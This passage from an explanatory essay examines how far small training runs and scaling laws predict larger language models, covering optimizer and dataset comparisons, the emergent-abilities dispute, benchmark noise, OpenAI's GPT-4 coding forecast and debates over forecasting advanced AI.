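The first two rows come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Training a transformer with 30 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the last row is calculated for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The figure of 352 therefore depends on extending the curves to more than 100,000 times as much compute, and the crossing example shows how sensitive such a calculation is to the slopes. The figure also depends on the assumption that developers sized their transformers by Kaplan's rule.

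The figure for 2017 has some independent support. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 60 from a statistical analysis of published models, and another of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The figure for 2023 has less support, because developers spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs. The researchers acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope.

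Most later changes to the transformer seem to have had little effect on the slope of its loss curve as compute increases. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its loss was higher than a modern transformer's at the same compute, but the two curves had nearly identical slopes. If that holds at larger sizes, developers could have judged these refinements from small runs. However, the experiment changed all four features together, so opposite effects on the slope could have cancelled out.

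The evidence on optimizers conflicts. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over SGD, a simpler method, did not depend on scale. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) tested five small transformers, using one training example per step. It reported scaling exponents of 0.021 for AdamW, the usual version of Adam, and 0.005 for SGD, which would make AdamW's advantage grow quickly with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer with SGD when they used more than 128 examples per step. Either result may be due to the settings used.

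When slopes differ, a method's compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the improvements they account for, up to 2023, give a gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute, but perhaps only 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models with no new ideas, its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

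The same reasoning implies that developers can miss an important design. An architecture that does slightly worse in every affordable test could still be better for a large model, but nobody would have a reason to build the large model and find out.

### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks, or doesn't

An advantage can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that AdamW needed 1.4 times as many training tokens as the best newer optimizers to reach the same loss at about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. Muon, one of the best optimizers, adjusts each table of parameters as a whole, whereas AdamW treats every parameter separately. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

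The ranking of the optimizers also depended on how much data the models were trained on. Muon did best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but two other new optimizers, Soap and Kron, did better than Muon at eight times. A developer who planned to train a model for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends could have chosen the wrong optimizer from a short test, even if the test used a model of the right size.

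*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the decline. With better rules for adjusting hyperparameters to model size, Muon, Soap and Shampoo all kept a lead of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The earlier study had also used formulas to set the hyperparameters of its largest models, but it checked them with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. If the formulas suited Muon less well, Muon's lead would have appeared to shrink as the models grew.

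Other recent results don't settle the matter:

- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found almost the same exponent, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW to reach a fixed loss, and the modified version 2.01 times less.
- *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that the gains of Muon and another optimizer, ADANA, diminished with scale. But raising one of ADANA's settings from 0.75 to 0.85 improved its scaling.
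- *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a change to Muon's *weight decay*, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters during training. About 90% of the reported gain disappeared at small scale once the researchers tuned the ordinary version equally well. The remainder grew from 10% to 21% of the original gap as the number of active parameters rose eightfold.

In the ADANA result, changing one setting changed the trend, so a measured slope depends on the rules for adjusting a method's hyperparameters as well as on the method itself. The practical stakes are moderate, since a lead of 1.4 times would save about 29% of the tokens needed to reach a given loss, and a lead of 1.1 times about 9%. Moonshot trusted a version of Muon enough to train Kimi K2, which is much larger than the models in these comparisons, but we don't know how AdamW would have done at that size.

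### Ranking 25 sets of training data

The comparisons above include only a few designs each. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide, a collection with 25 sets of training data and therefore 300 pairs to compare. Some of the sets are well-known collections of web text, and others are variants of these, for example without computer code or with a stricter quality filter.

Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 150 million parameters on different datasets and ranked the datasets by the models' average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. This ranking put about 80% of the pairs of datasets in the right order for models with 1 billion parameters, and about 60 pairs in the wrong order. The share in the right order rose fairly steadily as the researchers used more compute for the small models.

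Small models ranked the datasets much better on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, models that used a hundred-thousandth of the compute ranked them well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were hardly better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models. A benchmark is useful for ranking datasets if scores vary widely between datasets but little between repeated runs.

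Ranking models at one size cannot predict whether their order will change at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute. Fitting a curve adds errors, as it did with partial training runs. The high accuracy of the simple ranking method suggests that few pairs with a clear gap changed order. The researchers often saw the performance curves cross, but they could not easily distinguish real crossings from random variation.

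### Likelihood measures

Small models get most hard questions wrong, so their accuracy is little help in comparing the datasets they trained on. Suppose a question has four possible answers. A model trained on dataset P gives the correct answer a probability of 0.12, and a model trained on dataset Q gives it 0.18, but both give 0.30 to the same wrong answer. Both models get the question wrong, so they score the same on accuracy, but Q looks better when the models are scored by the probability they give the correct answer.

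Magnusson and colleagues found that measures of this kind were at least as good as accuracy for most small models. Ranking the data by the probability of the correct answer gave more than 80% decision accuracy on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the final model's compute, or roughly what it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters. Decision accuracy rose from about the level of guessing to 80% on two programming benchmarks, but stayed near guessing on two mathematics benchmarks. For models close to the final size, ordinary accuracy was the better guide.

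Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended the idea to whole solutions. They give a small model an expert's written solution and measure its prediction of each next token, for example by checking whether the expert's token is among its five most likely. They then average the results, sometimes weighting rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain more heavily. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the right steps. On DataDecide, their best measure ranked the data as well as direct testing did, with roughly a 10,000th of the compute. They selected it from 80 measures, so this result may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

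### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that DataDecide trains all models of a given size with the same settings, whatever the dataset. A company would tune its large model's settings to the data it had chosen, so it needs to know which dataset will be best after tuning. Comparing datasets with fixed settings may give the wrong answer.

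They demonstrated the problem with two versions of a web dataset, one of which had more of its repeated text removed. At one learning rate, a model with 125 million parameters did better with the original version. At a slightly higher rate, it did better with the version that had less repeated text. Both rates were typical choices.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If *η* is the learning rate, the change in loss on the test text is approximately

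−*aη* + ½*hη*².

Here *a* measures how well the correction from the training data matches the correction the test text would require, and *h* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. Suppose dataset P has *a* = 1.0 and *h* = 4, while Q has *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.05, P lowers the loss by 0.045 and Q by 0.0425, but at 0.2, P lowers it by 0.12 and Q by 0.14.

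At a very low learning rate the second term almost vanishes, so Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models perform poorly, but their ranking helps predict which datasets will work best for a large model. The team tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each, in more than 20,000 training runs. At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it exceeded 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. Choosing data with small models trained at ordinary rates could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25.

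Wang and colleagues call a Spearman correlation of 0.75 poor, while Magnusson and colleagues call a decision accuracy of about 80% a strong baseline. These results are similar, because for typical scores a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%. A correlation of 0.92 corresponds to about 88%, so the lower learning rate would roughly halve the number of pairs in the wrong order.

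Part of the method's success may come from how it was tested. At a tiny learning rate, a model's loss depends largely on how closely its training data resembles the test text. Ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures from the Pile, a large text collection that also supplied the main test text. But the method also improved the rankings on most of the question-answering benchmarks, where resemblance to the Pile should matter less. Neither study used models with more than about 1 billion parameters.

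### Recovering the choice of normalisation from small runs

The best example in favour of small experiments is the choice between putting a transformer's normalisation steps after each main step, as in the 2017 design (*post-norm*), and putting them before it (*pre-norm*). Baevski and Auli switched to pre-norm in 2018. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training data. Xiong and colleagues largely settled the question in 2020.

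Lourie and colleagues tried to recover the answer from models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They trained each design with many random combinations of hyperparameters, because small models need extensive tuning.

| Parameters | Pre-norm configurations | Post-norm configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 |

All these runs together took about as much compute as four or five runs with a billion parameters. The researchers fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. They also asked three other questions about each design:

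1. Had the search come close to the best possible settings? It had for both, but post-norm's best results were harder to find.
2. Did tuning get easier as the model grew? It became much easier for pre-norm, but only slightly easier for post-norm, which kept producing a cluster of mediocre runs.
3. Did models with the same loss do equally well on simple benchmarks? They did, whichever design they used.

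The third check matters because comparing losses is useful only if a lower loss means a more capable model. Lourie and colleagues expect this to hold whenever the training data is the same, but Tay and colleagues' results include exceptions. Three of their models reached a loss of 1.61 on the same data. The standard transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a model that shortens the text as it processes it scored 68.0, and a model whose encoder replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing tokens scored 58.9. Pre-norm and post-norm differ much less than these three designs do.

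Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the sizes tested. Post-norm had four times as many chances to find good settings at the two smaller sizes, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

The extrapolation was less decisive because its result depends on whether the two designs have the same irreducible loss. Pre-norm stays ahead if they do, but post-norm eventually overtakes it if each has its own. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it did better near the sizes they had measured, and because a design that is hard to tune may never reach its potential. Those are good reasons, but the researchers already knew which design the field had adopted. A team in 2018 with the same curves would have had to choose without knowing that.

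## Predicting what a model can do from its loss

Pre-norm won the comparison by Lourie and colleagues because it reached a lower loss for the same compute. But people who use a language model see whether it answers a question correctly or writes a program that runs, not its loss. A forecaster can predict the loss almost exactly without knowing whether the model will do either of those things.

One reason a model's loss may not show what it can do is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text is a step in a calculation, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token at those steps from 0.80 to 0.95. The loss on those tokens falls from 0.22 to 0.05, but the average over the whole text falls by less than 0.00002. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model was within 0.2%. For a loss of 2, an error of 0.2% is about 0.004, which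 is more than 200 times the change in the average.

### Success on a task with many steps

A modest improvement at each step can transform the results on a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task with 20 steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
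|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 7 | 0.02% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |

Each model makes three fewer mistakes than the one before, but success on the whole task stays close to zero for the first three models and then jumps to 36% for the fourth. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first two models would almost certainly score zero, and the third would score zero about three times in ten. Someone forecasting from those scores alone would have little reason to expect the fourth model's success rate.

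A forecast of the chance of success at each step would help, but it would have to be very accurate. A forecaster who expected 0.93 instead of 0.95 would predict 23% success on the whole task, and one who expected 0.97 would predict 54%.

Real mistakes are not independent, either. If a model with an average accuracy of 0.80 per step made all its mistakes on the same fifth of the tasks, it would complete the other 80% correctly. A model that checks its work may recover from a mistake, but one wrong step in a long argument can spoil everything after it. The formula explains why a score can rise sharply, but it is too crude to give a reliable forecast by itself.

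### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples from published results. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute), and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion (about 10²³ FLOP). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

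In one of these examples, developers suspected a flaw in the design when the model lacked scale. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

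In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in ability as models grow come mainly from how researchers score the answers. They gave four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply and pairs of four-digit numbers to add. Ability seemed to appear suddenly when the whole answer had to be right, but improved steadily with size when they counted the wrong tokens instead. When they gave the models more problems, even the smallest did better than chance. Its correct answers had been too rare for a shorter test to detect.

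They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, which give no partial credit. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they scored them with the *Brier score*, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. They also made image networks seem to acquire an ability suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

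Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks the whole answer matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much use. Wei agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes a similar objection from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) adds that we may not know how to divide many real tasks into predictable steps until someone has solved them.

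The two sides disagree less about the facts than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise. A hidden quantity that changes smoothly helps a forecaster only if it can be measured in small models and the forecaster knows how it relates to success on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a quantity for arithmetic, where the steps are obvious, but only after the larger models existed.

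Scoring rules also don't seem to explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that partly trained models began to improve on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, only once their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed in their random seeds. The models' results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so for such a task the best possible forecast may be the odds that a run will succeed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on continuous measures, but these include word length and vocabulary, which don't measure success on a task.

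A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The statistic divides the overall gain by the typical gain between neighbouring sizes. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the overall gain would be 85 points and the typical gain 10, giving a result of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence. The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests giving more weight to a claimed jump if it still appears when the metric, the prompt and the selection of test questions are changed.

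### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding

OpenAI had meanwhile tried to forecast an all-or-nothing score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. A model's *pass rate* on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = *aC*^(−*k*),

where *C* is training compute and *a* and *k* are positive constants.

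The logarithm makes extrapolation easier because it turns multiplication into addition. In the 20-step example, −ln(*p*²⁰) is 20 times the loss per step, so it falls smoothly if the loss does. Suppose the left side of OpenAI's formula is 3.0 for a model trained with a thousandth of the final compute, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by a third. With the final compute, it will be 0.89, and the geometric mean of the pass rates will have risen from 5% to 41%.

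OpenAI based its forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded the forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

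The omission matters more than one would expect from the number of problems. Very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate, so OpenAI's method requires every small model to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI hypothesised that the formula holds for all the problems. But it could not test this on problems that its small models never solved, which are the ones needed to find out whether a forecaster can predict a new ability.

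Running more attempts can extend the method a little. In the 20-step example, the model that gets 65% of steps right would complete the task about once in 5,500 attempts. The model that gets 50% right would complete it about once in a million. That many attempts is impractical for most tests, and someone would have to check every answer.

OpenAI also gives an example in which the trend among smaller models did not predict GPT-4's performance. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

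### The wrong answers in a multiple-choice test

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigated why performance on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast. The study followed each step in the calculation of a score, using 12 benchmarks and five families of models.

The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. The next step compares the correct answer with the listed wrong answers, and it reduced the share of questions with a correlation that strong to about 40%. Marking each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

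Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is difficult because the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the strongest wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.08. The larger model is three times as likely to write the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong because it gives a wrong answer a higher probability. The Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 study but did not restore the lost predictability, so a measure can be smooth and still be hard to predict.

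These correlations are for individual questions, but developers usually want to forecast performance on a whole benchmark, where some of the fluctuations cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks.

### How often scores follow the loss

Individual benchmarks are often irregular as well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in the study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether performance followed a simple formula such as

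*y* = *ae*^(*cL*) + *b*,

where *y* is the score, *L* is the loss on ordinary text, and the other letters are fitted constants. If the formula holds, a forecaster can convert a predicted loss into a predicted score.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this predictable way. On the others, as the loss improved, scores fell, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no clear trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. The 39% may overstate how many tasks can be forecast, because a formula can fit known results without predicting the next one.

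However, the figure depends on more than the tasks themselves. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models seemed to show no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer among Gadre and colleagues' models, whose losses covered a wider range. Some of the irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with a better test or a wider range of models.

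The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on programming languages. A model trained on web pages may converse well even if it predicts code badly, so its loss on code is a poor basis for forecasting its conversational ability.

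### Models with the same loss

Comparisons are much more reliable when the training data stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 snapshots of models to find out what determines the relation between loss on ordinary text and loss on test answers. They fitted the formula

*L*₂ = *K*(*L*₁ − *E*₁)^*κ* + *E*₂.

*L*₁ is the loss on ordinary text, *L*₂ is the loss on the correct answers to test questions, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each, and *K* and *κ* are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve a great deal, but changing the architecture moved it only slightly, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which uses no attention and instead carries a compressed summary of the text forward.

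The table compares Mamba and Llama models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. The version of the Pile used here excludes copyrighted text.

| Training data | Loss on unseen text from the same source (Mamba / Llama) | Average loss on correct test answers (Mamba / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 / 2.90 | 3.88 / 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 / 2.75 | 4.70 / 4.68 |
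| C4 | 3.17 / 3.17 | 4.75 / 4.78 |

When trained on the same data, the two architectures differ in loss on the test answers by at most 0.16. Changing the data but not the architecture changes the loss by up to 0.87. The architectures match less closely on some individual benchmarks. On ARC Easy, for example, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu had losses of 5.27 and 5.73.

This result is compatible with the irregular scores on most of the 46 tasks, because a forecaster can know that two models lie on the same curve without knowing its shape. Suppose designs A and B, trained on the same data, both score 25% until their loss reaches 2.2, then both score 60% at a loss of 2.0. Design B reaches every loss with half the compute that A needs. A team that tests only small models, with losses above 2.2, can't predict the 60% score, but it can correctly choose B, because B will need half the compute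 to reach whatever score A reaches.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) use the same argument to justify comparing architectures by loss alone. The argument doesn't hold for tasks on which scores fall as loss improves, because the design with the lower loss would do worse. It also doesn't apply to choosing training data, because different data puts the models on different curves. To compare datasets, developers can instead use the likelihood measures from DataDecide, which score a small model's answers to the test questions themselves.

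The evidence that equal loss means equal capability is also narrow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the probability of correct answers rather than how many questions the models got right, and their formula fits even on ARC Challenge, where Mamba never beat chance. Accuracy also depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers, as the 2024 study of multiple-choice tests found. Lourie and colleagues did compare accuracy, but only for small models on simple benchmarks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves mention that gradually adding layers to a model during training changed the relation between loss and accuracy.

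Training after pretraining, called post-training, can eliminate the relationship between a model's pretraining loss and its capabilities. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Reasoning models have since gained much more from post-training, and two models with the same pretraining loss may receive very different amounts of it. Predicting the finished model's capability then requires a separate forecast for each stage, and errors can accumulate across stages.

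### Benchmarks that hide real differences

Some benchmarks are poor guides because their scores fluctuate too much. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues compare the spread of scores between models with the random variation within one training run. They define *signal* as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. *Noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few snapshots, divided by the average of those scores.

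Suppose several models score between 40% and 44% on one benchmark and between 36% and 48% on another, averaging 42% on both. If the standard deviation between snapshots is 0.3 points on the first benchmark and 2 points on the second, their signal-to-noise ratios are about 13 and 6. The first benchmark is better for choosing between the models, even though their scores on it span only four points.

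Heineman and colleagues tested the idea with DataDecide, using models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how datasets would rank for models with 1 billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated strongly with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. On ARC Challenge, the score of a single model with 1 billion parameters varied by up to 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 snapshots.

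Heineman and colleagues also found some support for their conjecture that noise limits the accuracy of level predictions. They used small models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks, first predicting its loss on each task and then converting that loss to a score. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks with noisier scores (correlation 0.65). The error was only about 2 to 3% on four benchmarks, including MMLU, so accurate forecasts of task scores are possible. But these four differed in how noisy they were, and a close forecast on the noisiest may be partly luck.

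Some of this noise is easy to remove. Averaging a model's scores over several snapshots consistently improved the predictions. Dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark also gave better results, even when fewer than half of the questions remained. These methods help when small models already differ in ability, but they can't reveal a difference on a task that every small model fails.

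## What this implies for forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI, meaning systems that do most intellectual work at least as well as people, mostly concern tasks that no current model can do. How useful today's models are for predicting such systems depends on whether developers scale up the current design, modify it or replace it.

### If developers enlarge the present design

A developer who keeps the design, data and training recipe the same can forecast the loss of a much larger model from smaller ones. Marin did this to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the full run's compute. A design that beats another should also stay ahead at larger sizes if its lead is clear at several smaller sizes and its loss falls at least as fast. Neither forecast is reliable very far beyond the sizes tested, because small errors in the fitted curves grow.

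Forecasting what new capabilities the larger model will have is much harder. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing developers' progress by *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction of text. But in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, he concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

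Pachocki also expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as the loss approaches its unknown floor. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.40, and increasing it from 10 billion to 70 billion lowers the loss by another 0.16. If Pachocki is right, a forecaster who expects the second increase to add less than half as much capability as the first could be badly wrong.

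### If developers alter its training or add parts

A forecast based on pretraining becomes much less useful once developers change the stages that follow it. Pachocki points out that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses. If so, a forecaster who looked only at loss would have expected little progress in almost three years.

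Such a forecast works better as a rough minimum. Developers usually keep a new training method or tool only if it helps, so the finished system should do at least about as well as the bare model. The minimum is only rough because a change that helps in one respect can hurt in another, as the security patches in Linux did. How far the system will exceed the minimum is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from instruction training that ranged from nothing to several thousandfold, depending on the task.

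A developer can test a planned change on a smaller or older model, although some methods help only large models. Outsiders often don't know what the developer is planning. They also have to specify which system they are forecasting, since changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by as much as 80 points.

### If developers replace it

Measurements of the transformer will not show how its successor's loss falls with compute, just as the LSTM's curve did not show how the transformer's loss would fall. Forecasters may also get no warning, because a design whose loss falls faster with compute may still do worse than existing designs in every test that anyone can afford to run.

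Some knowledge of the present design carries over to its replacement. Companies have little reason to switch to a design that does worse overall, so the old design's performance is a reasonable minimum for the new one at the time they adopt it. They may also keep parts of the old design, as the developers of Stockfish and Kimi K3 did. But forecasters need evidence from outside the present design to estimate when a replacement will come and how good it will eventually be.

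### Whether known methods are enough

In 2016, the year before the transformer appeared, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that there was a more than 10% chance that developers would build human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He noted that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how to think, and he knew of no convincing argument that learning algorithms would fall short of human-level AI. He thought that even in 1990, someone forced to describe how such an AI might work could easily have given these methods a 10% to 20% chance.

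Christiano's case has grown stronger since then, because larger networks trained on more data have learned to program and do mathematics. He was less clearly right about the training method. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely one, but language models first became powerful through pretraining on text and only later gained a great deal from reinforcement learning.

His prediction depends on what counts as a fundamentally new idea, and people can disagree about that, as they do about reasoning models. A broader definition makes the prediction more likely to come true but less informative about the resulting system.

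Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who draws on neuroscience, disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be, but both think language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for an AI that could run a company or do innovative science by itself. They expect such an AI to use something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which they believe is much the same for vision, movement and language. George compares language models to airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose approach lagged far behind airships before overtaking them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

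The best argument for this view is that the brain already does what advanced AI would have to do, and it does not work like a language model. A brain-like program's poor results today would not rule out later success, since the ranking of designs can change as they are scaled up. But the fact that another design can work doesn't show that language models can't. Byrnes, in his reply to George, explicitly assumes that language models will fall short and doesn't defend the assumption, because George already shares it. Also, the design that started behind won in the airship comparison, but this doesn't always happen. The Performer, a transformer variant whose attention needs less compute, started far behind in the tests by Tay and colleagues and remained far behind.

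New evidence may not settle the matter soon. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. Some participants expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, while others expected a plateau. Each side could interpret the same result to fit its view. If a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, those who expected slow progress could see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. For such a result to be informative, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on which software to use and what score would change their minds.

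### Erdil's case against extrapolation

Erdil asks what each task requires rather than which design will win. He trusts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already partly do, but not for tasks it can't do at all. He criticises Frey and Osborne's forecast, Andrew Ng's table, and a 2012 forecast by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that the rest would take a century or more.

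Erdil's most recent example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows:

1. Language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those would be worth the cost. That makes 4.6% of all tasks.
2. Automation would save 30% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the tasks would become 15% cheaper.
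3. Work that costs 15% less is about 17.6% more productive, because 1/0.85 is 1.176.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8%.

Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is like today's language models but better. He objects that future systems will be able to do tasks that today's can't. If they could affect 60% of tasks instead of 20%, for instance, the same calculation would give 2.4%. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast period is not over, so it is too early to tell which of them is right.

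OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability fits Erdil's distinction, since it covered only problems that the company's small models could sometimes solve. But as the likelihood measures showed, a model may fail every attempt at a problem while giving steadily higher probability to the right steps. A better test can therefore turn a task that AI apparently "can't do at all" into one with results that forecasters can extrapolate from.

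### Reasoning from the brain

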